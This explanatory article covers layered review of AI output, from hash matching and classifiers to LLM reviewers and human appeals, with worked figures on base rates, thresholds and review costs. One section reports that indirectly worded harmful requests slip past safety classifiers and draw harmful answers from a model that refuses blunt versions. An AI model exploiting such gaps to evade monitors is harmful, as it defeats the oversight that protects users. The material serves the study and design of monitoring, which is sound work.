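# Filtering AI output at scale: how budget, volume and context limit automated and human review

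## What downstream filtering is and how layered review works

Downstream filtering means checking an AI system's output after it is produced and deciding whether to show it, hold it back or remove it. The filter can be a list of forbidden phrases, a small statistical model, a large language model with a written policy, or a human reviewer. Filtering doesn't change the model that wrote the output, unlike upstream measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or cleaning its training data.

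Most knowledge about running such checks at scale comes from content moderation, in which social media companies find and remove posts that break their rules. AI developers adopted many of the tools and much of the vocabulary for a somewhat different job. Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are bad, meaning harmful, against the rules, or false in a way that matters.

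### Where the checking happens

The developer that runs the model can check each reply before the user sees it. A platform, school or court can then check the reply again if the user posts, submits or files it there.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud and runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, separates "upstream refusals", where classifiers reject a request before it reaches the generator, from "downstream blocking". OpenAI's downstream blocking includes a check on the generator's input and another on the finished picture before the user sees it, though strictly only the second is a downstream filter. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using large language models for a "second opinion" in moderating its platforms, according to Tech Policy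 Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

The developer can see the whole conversation and often the account's history. The platform receives only the text or picture that somebody pasted and may not know that a model made it, but it can see where the item is shared and whether anyone complains.

### One reply, layer by layer

Hardly anyone can afford to have the best available reviewer check every output. Layered review runs cheap checks first so that fewer items reach the expensive ones. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that tries stolen passwords on a company's login page, and the model writes it.

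The first layer is usually matching, in which software compares the output with records of material that people have already judged bad, either digital fingerprints ("hashes") of known images or a blocklist of phrases and web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists hash-matching and blocklists among its guardrails, including lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material. Matching costs almost nothing to run, and an exact match is hard to dispute. But the password program passes because it is new and has no match on record. Most generated text is also new, so matching is less useful for AI output than for a platform where people repeatedly upload the same files.

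Next comes a small classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new item a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples for such a model, which never receives the policy and has to infer the rule from the labels. It is fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. In the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.5 (system card dated April 2026), OpenAI uses the classifier only to determine whether content concerns cybersecurity. A homework question about encryption would go through to the next layer along with the password program, but a cake recipe would not. A classifier in this position can pass on too much, since a better check follows, but it must miss very little because the later layers never receive the content it doesn't pass on.

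The third layer is an LLM reviewer, a large language model that takes a written policy and an item and returns a verdict, usually with its reasoning. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way, and an operator can rewrite the policy without retraining them. However, this approach takes enough time and compute that OpenAI says it is hard to extend to all of a platform's content. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. For GPT-5.5, a similar model classifies each reply using a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks the high-risk ones. If it works as intended, it blocks the password program.

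A human reviewer may come next. On a social platform, the reviewer typically looks at a single post that software or another user has flagged. With GPT-5.5, an account that reaches a defined level of cyber risk may instead go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict or ban the account. The reply that first raised concern may never be read by anyone but the user.

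The last step is the appeal, in which a person affected by a decision asks for another review. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to contest removals. A chatbot user whose question is blocked can rephrase it and try again, which is easier than appealing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme prevents some disputes by verifying the identity of security professionals and then allowing them more. Appeals reveal wrongful blocks but not output that should have been blocked, since a user who received what he wanted has no reason to appeal.

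A layer can also run asynchronously, checking text without holding up its delivery. Microsoft (2023) described a filtering option of this kind, which customers had to apply for, and warned that some harmful passages may reach the user before the filter's signal does. OpenAI also runs its internal LLM reviewer asynchronously in some circumstances, to keep the product fast while retaining the ability to intervene.

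### Counting hits and misses

A classifier's score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the filter flags an output. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that customers can make this kind of choice by setting the severity level at which the filter acts for each category of content, separately for prompts and replies. The ten outputs below and their scores are invented.

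| Output | Score | Really bad? | Flagged at a threshold of 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to burn down a named neighbour's house | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph of racial slurs | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| History lesson that quotes a slur | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| Fake bank e-mail asking for a password | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| Murder scene for a crime novel | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Advice on sharpening kitchen knives | 0.38 | No | No |
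| Medicine leaflet with the wrong maximum dose | 0.31 | Yes | No |
| Cover letter for a job | 0.12 | No | No |
| Summary of a novel | 0.07 | No | No |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 0.02 | No | No |

Four of the ten outputs are bad, so the prevalence, the share of all outputs that are bad, is 40%. The filter catches three of those four, so its recall is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. It wrongly flags two of the six acceptable outputs, a false alarm rate of 33%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here three out of five, or 60%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.80, the filter flags only the threat and the slurs, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. At 0.30, the filter catches all four bad outputs but also flags three of the six acceptable ones, so precision is 57%.

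Real prevalence is usually far lower than in a table of ten. In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, an excerpt from a book on platform moderation, Gillespie (2018) quotes Twitter's head of trust and safety as saying in 2014 that if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the remainder would still come to about 150,000 a month. Gillespie also shows how loosely people use the word "accuracy". One nudity detector had a claimed accuracy of 94% and a false positive rate of 5%, and he takes the 94% to mean recall, the share of nude images the software finds. Another tool's claimed figures were 99% and 7%. Neither pair of figures is enough to calculate precision, which also depends on the proportion of images that are nude.

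The threat and the slurs are obvious violations, which a reader with no special knowledge would recognise in a second or two. The medicine leaflet is a subtle error, a harmful or false output that looks acceptable unless the checker has extra time, knowledge or context. Its wording and sober tone match those of a correct leaflet and only the dose is wrong, so a checker has to know the right dose or look it up. Other subtle errors depend on the situation. "Your new front door looks lovely" would be a pleasant note to a friend, but it is frightening if the user mentioned ten messages earlier that the recipient had moved house to get away from him.

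This limits what layering can do. A more expensive reviewer that reads the same leaflet, with no reference to check it against, may do little better than the cheap one. At a threshold of 0.50, the leaflet is not passed to the more expensive reviewer at all.

### The cost of checking, and the argument from scale

Producing one more output costs very little, but checking it requires compute, time or paid labor. If people spent ten seconds on each of the invented service's 100 million daily outputs, the work would take about 278,000 hours a day, or some 35,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Software is cheaper, but it still uses compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches.

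Platforms faced this imbalance long before chatbots. In 2009, by Gillespie's account, 150 of Facebook's 850 employees moderated content, one click at a time, and the company then outgrew the method. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) observes that a workforce is much harder and more expensive to expand than a user base, and that the expense may keep small companies from starting at all. Language models have since made it even easier to produce accounts and posts. Kyle Kingsbury, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2025), suspected that a spam campaign was using a language model to assess a server on the social network Mastodon, write a plausible application for an account and then post advertising. "I don't know how to run a community forum in this future," he wrote. A machine could write each fake application in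 moments, but a volunteer had to take time to judge it, and a wrong rejection would have shut out a real person.

Scale is also the usual argument for automating the work. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, cites 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video a day. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls the scale of content the most important argument for some form of automation. In his 2020 article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie disagrees. He argues that the platforms' enormous size makes automation seem desirable and even inevitable, but that even if it could work, "it is not clear that we should" do it.

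People cannot look at everything because there is too much of it. Concluding that machines should decide also requires assuming that somebody must look at everything, that a machine's decision is better than none, and that the service has to be this large. Gillespie's earlier excerpt gives a reason to doubt the second assumption: moderation decisions are judgments of value and offence, often with no right answer outside a particular community. A small episode in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* supports this doubt. The researchers set a model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong.

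Gillespie himself made a better argument for automation than volume, which is that moderation harms the people who do it. Given that harm, he wrote in a passage quoted by *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), "there is simply no other ethical way to do it". This argument would apply to a small service too.

The argument from scale is weaker for AI output in that a developer chooses how much its model produces and for whom, whereas a platform cannot choose what its users write. A developer can also withhold a capability instead of trying to police it. OpenAI, for example, reserves its most advanced cyber assistance for verified users. But the argument is also stronger, because no staff, however large, could review replies as quickly as users expect them. Any check before delivery therefore has to be automated, and Gillespie's objection applies mainly to how much the filter should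 decide alone.

### How AI output differs from a user's post

Platforms rely heavily on their users to find problem content. Users flag what offends them, the flagged content goes to reviewers, and content that nobody flags tends to stay up, as Gillespie notes. But a chatbot's reply is often private and has only one reader. That reader has little reason to report the password program if he asked for it, or a wrong dose if he doesn't know it's wrong. A feedback button helps only with faults that the reader can see, so the developer has to look for the rest.

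Timing also differs. Nearly all large platforms publish posts first and filter them afterwards, so a post may stay up for hours or days before anyone removes it. Removing it late still protects people who haven't seen it yet. A private reply may have only one reader, in which case a check that finishes five minutes later is too late to protect anyone from that reply, although it may justify action against the account. To protect that reader, the check has to finish within seconds or keep pace with the text as it appears.

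A model can also repeat the same error many times. A thousand people who post about a medicine will make many different mistakes, but one model may give the same wrong dose to a thousand people who ask. Because the wording changes each time, a matching filter will miss the repeats, and a classifier that scored the first reply low will probably score the others low too. Gillespie distinguishes idiosyncratic errors from systemic ones, such as image software that consistently misjudges black skin. With AI output, both the generator and the filter can make systemic errors, and on the same items. Repetition also helps the developer, because finding one error can lead to a correction for every later user, whereas a platform cannot retrain its members.

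Most of these conditions reverse once somebody posts the reply in public. Other people can read and report it, and removing it hours later still does some good. But the conversation that produced it is usually unavailable, so a platform's reviewer has to judge the text without it.

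## Setting the threshold when bad output is rare

Four of the ten outputs in the earlier table were bad, but in the invented service with 100 million outputs a day, only one in a thousand is. When bad outputs are this rare, a filter that catches most of them and rarely flags good ones can still be wrong most of the times it flags something.

### Why most flags are wrong

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. The filter rightly flags a share pr of all outputs and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

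precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the service's first filter has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the 100,000 bad outputs it catches 95,000 and misses 5,000. It also flags 1% of the 99.9 million acceptable outputs, which is 999,000. That makes 1,094,000 flags, of which 95,000 are right, so precision is about 8.7%. The same filter would look very different on other mixtures of good and bad:

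| Prevalence | Precision (recall 95%, false alarm rate 1%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Psychologists call the habit of ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy, a term that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. The mistake is easy to make with safety classifiers because test sets often contain about as many bad items as good ones. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, recalculates precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Correcting for prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At 1% prevalence, it finds that a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false alarm rate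 is 9.4 times as high.

A filter with 8.7% precision can still be useful. Bad outputs are 87 times as common among flagged items as in all traffic, and the next layer has to check about 1.1 million items instead of 100 million. Whether that is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged outputs. If it sends them to a second check, it can correct most of the 999,000 mistakes at some expense. If it deletes them, it removes 999,000 acceptable replies a day to stop 95,000 bad ones.

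If the service grows to a billion outputs a day and the rates stay the same, precision is still 8.7%, but the filter now misses 50,000 bad outputs a day and wrongly flags 9.99 million acceptable ones. At ten seconds an item, checking the flags takes about 3,800 people working eight-hour shifts, up from 380 before the growth. To keep the number of false flags where it was, the developer has to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. With the same filter, the developer can do that only by raising the threshold, which means catching a smaller share of the bad outputs.

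### Why subtle errors suffer most

How much recall falls when the threshold rises depends on how differently the filter scores bad and acceptable outputs. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology and engineering, represents the scores as two bell curves, one for acceptable outputs and one for bad outputs. In the simplest version, the curves have the same width and the one for bad outputs is further to the right. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime").

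The threshold is a vertical line across both curves. The share of acceptable outputs to the right of the line is the false alarm rate, and the share of bad outputs to the right is the recall. Moving the line left raises both. Separating the curves further requires a better filter or more information about each output.

A false alarm rate of 1% puts the line 2.33 standard deviations above the peak of the acceptable curve. Recall is the share of the bad curve beyond that point. The last column below shows how many acceptable outputs the invented service would have to flag each day to reach 80% recall.

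| d′ | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | False alarm rate needed for 80% recall | Daily false flags at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 0.08% | About 80,000 |
| 2 | 37% | 12% | About 12 million |
| 1 | 9% | 44% | About 44 million |

A paragraph of slurs might sit at a distance of 4 from acceptable output, since few acceptable outputs resemble it. A subtle error sits much closer. A filter that can't check doses will give the incorrect medicine leaflet from the earlier table the same score as a correct one. In that case d′ is zero, and the filter flags wrong leaflets exactly as often as right ones, 1% of the time.

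An average recall figure hides the difference between obvious and subtle errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bad outputs, of which 900 are obvious, with a d′ of 4, and 100 are subtle, with a d′ of 1. At a 1% false alarm rate, the filter catches about 858 of the obvious ones and 9 of the subtle ones. The developer can accurately report 87% recall even though the filter misses 91 of the 100 subtle errors. The figure also depends on the mix of errors chosen for the test set. If half the bad outputs in real traffic are subtle, the same filter's recall there is about 52%.

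Lowering the threshold would catch more errors, but it would also flag too many acceptable outputs to be practical. As the table shows, to catch 80% of the errors at a distance of 1, the filter has to flag 44 million acceptable outputs a day, which is close to sending everything to the next layer. Most of the extra flags would be ordinary replies that score slightly above average.

### Tests on explicit and implicit harm

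Recent tests show the same pattern in real scores, which don't form two neat bell curves. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, which differ only in how openly they state the aim. Language models checked that the intent had stayed the same, and two people confirmed it on a sample. Karne set the threshold of each of four text classifiers so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, then ran the classifiers on all the versions.

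| Classifier | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

In the two-curve model, Llama Guard 3's results correspond to a d′ of about 3.9 for the blunt versions and 1.3 for the indirect ones. The LLM reviewer, gpt-oss-safeguard, is the least sensitive to wording but has the lowest recall on blunt requests.

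Indirect requests can still draw harmful answers from a model that refuses the blunt versions. Karne tested this by putting both kinds of request to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open chat model from Google. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version and answered a softer one. In 297 of those cases, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request. The classifiers missed between 153 and 321 of the 344. With the permitted false alarm rate raised to 10%, they still missed more than a third on average, and that rate would mean about 10 million false flags a day in the invented service.

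Karne's classifiers read users' prompts, so their flag rates can't be assumed to apply to a filter that reads replies. A reply to a veiled question may state what the question only implied, which would make the reply easier to catch. But *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), a study on detecting hidden emotional harm in chatbot conversations, also reports that classifiers trained on toxic language did poorly and that Llama Guard 3 did only moderately better.

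Both tests suggest that the classifiers respond to how an item sounds. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, and found that its recall fell as the researchers included more nuanced examples of hate. In one dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless messages it wrongly blocked contained profanity. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of models used as moderators, gives the example of a sentence saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The sentence contains no slur, and a model that raised few false alarms let it through. In the same comparison, the specialised safety classifiers had lower false alarm rates than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%. However, two of these classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items respectively. Some of those items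 involved kinds of harm that the classifiers' makers never claimed to cover.

*Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people can agree on implicit harm. Without such agreement, many of these "misses" would be differences of opinion. The study's ten annotators sorted 7,110 short videos into four kinds of harm and a harmless category. One kind was content that promotes distorted values without breaking an explicit rule, such as a video that treats pregnancy as a reason to leave a partner. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.82 overall and 0.79 for that category. They had trained together for three rounds, so the result shows that a team can learn to apply a definition consistently, but not whether the wider public would accept the definition.

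Retraining a filter can make it better at separating harmful from harmless text, which changing the threshold cannot do. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests. Its recall on new indirect requests that Gemma had answered rose from 24% to 89%, while false alarms on ordinary prompts stayed below 1%. But false alarms rose from 0.4% to 9% on harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

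### Weighing misses against false alarms

Once the filter is as good as the developer can make it, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm from a miss and A the harm from a false alarm. If an output has a probability q of being bad, letting it through causes an average harm of qM, and flagging it causes an average harm of (1 − q)A. The operator should flag it when qM is larger, which happens when q is greater than A / (A + M). If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about a 1% chance of being bad. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%.

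The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, so that one in ten outputs scored 0.10 is bad. A developer who adjusts the scores on a test set that is half bad will get scores far too high for traffic in which one output in a thousand is bad. Comparing whole settings is often easier. The table does this for the filter with a d′ of 4, using one false alarm as the unit.

| | False alarm rate 1%, recall 95% | False alarm rate 0.1%, recall 82% |
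|---|---|---|
| Misses a day | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| False flags a day | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | About 1.5 million | About 1.9 million |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | About 1.05 million | About 0.28 million |

The lower threshold, with its 1% false alarm rate, is better if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, but much worse if a miss is only 10 times as harmful. Nobody can measure the harm of a threat or a wrong dose exactly, but a rough estimate of the ratio is often enough to choose a threshold.

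The threshold also has to suit the next layer's capacity. Suppose that layer can handle 200,000 items a day. The 1% setting sends it 1,094,000, so most would wait unread, even if weighing misses against false alarms favored that setting. The 0.1% setting sends about 182,000, which fits. The additional misses are mostly subtle errors. At the 0.1% setting, the filter catches 14% of the bad outputs at a distance of 2 and about 2% of those at a distance of 1. When the queue is full, each false alarm also does more harm, because it takes the place of an item that might have been bad. If the service grows tenfold and the next layer's capacity stays the same, even a filter that never raised a false alarm would have a million bad outputs a day to pass on, five times what the layer can handle.

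The seriousness of errors, the prevalence of bad output and d′ all vary with the kind of harm, so a single threshold will be wrong for most kinds. A low threshold that produces many false alarms is justified for weapon instructions but not for mild rudeness. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network Bluesky was right 94% of the time when it labelled a post as nudity, but only 67% of the time for intolerance and 51% for rudeness. Across all kinds of harm, its precision was 84%, but it found only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample.

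Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has begun to write this reasoning into rules. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* asks companies that match images against known illegal material to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". Its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns intimate images shared without consent, adds that if a tool is set to favour recall, people will probably need to check a larger share of what it detects. The companion *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* says that share should depend on confidence in the tool, the severity of the harm and the effect of a wrong decision, which are close to the terms of the formula. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, objects that even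 a small number of false positives can interfere disproportionately with free expression, however worthy the aim. That is an argument for a much larger A in the formula.

The harm from a false alarm can also rise sharply from one day to the next. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that on 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of the American protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes, at the height of a national day of action. A suspension that short would matter little to most accounts in most weeks. In Brazil the same month, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

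### Meta's higher threshold of January 2025

Meta is the best-documented case of a company deliberately changing its thresholds. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (7 January 2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. The filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but would now look only for illegal and severe ones, and Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on the rest. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also make fewer wrongful removals.

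His main reason was the effect of the base-rate problem on innocent users. He said that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. Meta estimated its actual errors as a share of removals, not of all posts. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That implies at least a couple of hundred thousand wrongful removals a day, even though a precision of 80% to 90% is far above the invented filter's 8.7%. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change, arguing that automated flagging always produces false positives.

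Critics objected less to a higher threshold than to how Meta introduced it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, noted concerns in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had acted hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of the effects on human rights. The Board also asked whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis. A single worldwide threshold assumes that M is the same everywhere, so that a missed call to violence does the same harm in every country. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that reducing mistakes could help both free expression and marginalised users, but condemned the way Meta had loosened its rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech at the same time.

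That overlap makes the results hard to interpret. Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise in violent content to the effort to reduce mistakes. This is what the two-curve model predicts. But SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, pointed out that Meta had also changed its definitions of a violation, and a narrower rule reduces the number of violations even if people post the same things. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals for hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million in a quarter, the lowest since 2018. That fall could reflect fewer mistakes, looser rules or more missed violations.

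The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after, while violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that the total number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content. As a share of all comments, abuse therefore rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%, and threats rose by about two thirds rather than fourfold.

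CCDH also used language models to find the abuse, and human checks found their results about 79% accurate, so the base-rate problem applies to its own count. If the models had wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless comments, they would have produced about 11,000 false hits before the change and 28,000 after it, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Meta questioned the findings, and a spokesman quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) said that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. The rise in threats per comment is still large enough to take seriously, but the study can't separate the effect of the threshold from those of looser rules and a more political feed.

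Ynet reports that Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports, which were supposed to replace the filters, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the missing removals would surely have been mistakes, so nobody needed to report that content. Private chatbot replies draw even fewer reports than public posts, so almost everything a filter stops catching there will go unnoticed. False alarms also usually do less damage there, since the user loses nothing he has published. For both reasons, the threshold should be lower for private replies than for public posts, as long as the next layer can handle the extra flags.

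## Fitting automated checks to a compute budget

A developer who lowers a filter's threshold sends more work to the next check, which is usually a slower and more expensive model. Let N be the number of outputs, c₁ the price of running the cheap check on one output, c₂ the price of the expensive check, and s the share of outputs that the cheap check flags. Then

cost = N × c₁ + N × s × c₂

If the first check uses c₁ compute per output and the second uses c₂, running the second check on all N outputs takes N × c₂. Running the first check on everything and the second only on the fraction s that the first flags takes c₁/c₂ + s times that amount, so two stages use less compute whenever the sum is below 1. If the first check uses a third as much compute per output as the second, no threshold can cut the total by more than two thirds. If the first check flags 10% of outputs, two stages can't save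 more than 90%, even if the first check uses no compute.

### What a second check does to the errors

In the invented service, the first filter flags 1,094,000 of the 100 million daily outputs, so s is about 1.1%. Suppose an LLM reviewer reads only those items, with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90,250 of the 95,000 bad outputs among them and 49,950 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Precision rises from 8.7% to about 64%. But the LLM reviewer clears 4,750 bad outputs that the first filter had caught, so total misses grow from 5,000 to 9,750.

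The rates of the two checks multiply. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. A third check as good as the LLM reviewer would cut false alarms to about 2,500 but raise misses to about 14,300.

A false alarm rate of 5% is probably optimistic, because the acceptable outputs that reach the LLM reviewer are the ones that look bad, such as a history lesson that quotes a slur. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measured this effect with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless prompts about computer security. With a false alarm rate of 14%, the LLM reviewer in the example would pass on about 140,000 acceptable outputs, and precision would be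 39% instead of 64%.

### The bill at 2026 prices

Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each review uses 1,500 input tokens, for the policy and the item, and 200 output tokens, for the verdict and some reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so each review would cost 2.5 cents. On 10 October 2026, *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, from the price tracker CostBench, listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, so a review with Luna would cost a hundredth as much.

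The table applies these prices to the invented service, on the assumptions that the first filter costs one cent per 1,000 outputs, or $1,000 a day, and that both models are equally accurate. In the middle column, the developer has lowered the first filter's threshold until it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs. This raises the filter's recall to about 99% in the two-curve model with a d′ of 4.

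| | LLM reads flags, first filter at 1% false alarms | LLM reads flags, first filter at 5% false alarms | LLM reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reviews a day | 1.09 million | 5.09 million | 100 million |
| Daily cost with GPT-6 Luna | $1,300 | $2,300 | $25,000 |
| Daily cost with GPT-6 Astra | $28,000 | $128,000 | $2.5 million |
| Bad outputs missed | 9,750 | About 5,900 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged at the end | 49,950 | About 250,000 | About 5 million |

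With GPT-6 Astra, lowering the first filter's threshold costs about $26 for each additional bad output caught, and going from there to reading everything costs about $2,700 for each. With GPT-6 Luna, the same two steps cost about 26 cents and $26. Catching a serious harm may well be worth $26, so at Luna's prices the compute cost alone is a weak reason not to read everything. The five million wrongful flags are a stronger reason, although there would be fewer of them if the model made fewer mistakes on ordinary outputs than on suspicious ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

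The cost also depends on how soon the result is needed. OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch jobs, which can wait, and double for its fast mode, so a check that holds up a reply may cost four times as much as the same check run afterwards. The policy text is the same in every review, so it can be billed at the tenth of the input price that OpenAI charges for recently processed text. Longer reasoning raises the cost, to 6.5 cents per review if GPT-6 Astra writes 1,000 tokens instead of 200.

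Review with GPT-6 Luna costs far less than a 2022 industry estimate suggested for generative AI. Albergotti (2022), in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques*, reported that Hive, a moderation company, charged about 25 cents to scan 1,000 items with conventional classifiers. Its chief executive, Kevin Guo, estimated that generative AI would cost roughly 100 times as much, and said it was also much less accurate in his test. At the lengths assumed here, 1,000 reviews now cost 25 cents with GPT-6 Luna, about the same as Hive's classifiers, and $25 with the flagship GPT-6 Astra, which is close to Guo's estimate.

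A smaller model for the second stage saves money only if it is accurate enough. *GMP* (2026) tested models on content that breaks several rules at once and on rules that change. The large models GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were near the top, but the much cheaper Gemma-3-27B placed in the middle to upper range on one of the two tasks. It still made many mistakes on that task, where its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58 out of a possible 1.

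*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched or beat frontier models in seven areas of harm at 1% of their size. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, a company that sells content-labelling tools, so independent tests would carry more weight. In the Google DeepMind study, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage at every budget.

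### Reviewing one item for many

Another way to save money is to avoid reviewing the same thing twice. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that does this. Google wanted to check its image ads for nudity and sexual content with a language model that could read images, but could not afford to run the model on all of them. The team started with 400 million ads collected over 30 days.

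Software first selected candidate images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations, or, in some cases, scored above a threshold on an older classifier. It measured resemblance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar images get similar lists.

The system then dropped images that the language model had reviewed on earlier days, repeated copies in the current batch, ads that were no longer active and ads that already had a label. It clustered the remaining images by similarity and picked one from each cluster, aiming for as much variety as possible.

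About 400,000 images, 0.1% of the original set, reached the language model. Policy experts had written and compared several versions of its instructions, which included questions such as whether the image contained sexually suggestive content. An automatic method then tuned the instructions on labelled examples. This work was needed only once for each policy.

Finally, the system copied each verdict to near-duplicates of the reviewed image, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. It also used the newly labelled images as examples for choosing candidates in the next round.

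The system needed less than a thousandth of the reviews that checking every ad would have taken. It labelled about twice as many images as a non-LLM model did, with higher precision, and the team bases its claim of twice the recall on this result. The team doesn't give either recall as a percentage, so recall could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The system also helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy.

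Clustering divides the second term of the cost formula, which covers the expensive check, by the average number of items each review covers. If one review settles ten near-copies, that term falls to a tenth. This is safe when the copies are alike in the respect being checked. Two images that look nearly the same, for example, will usually either both show nudity or both not.

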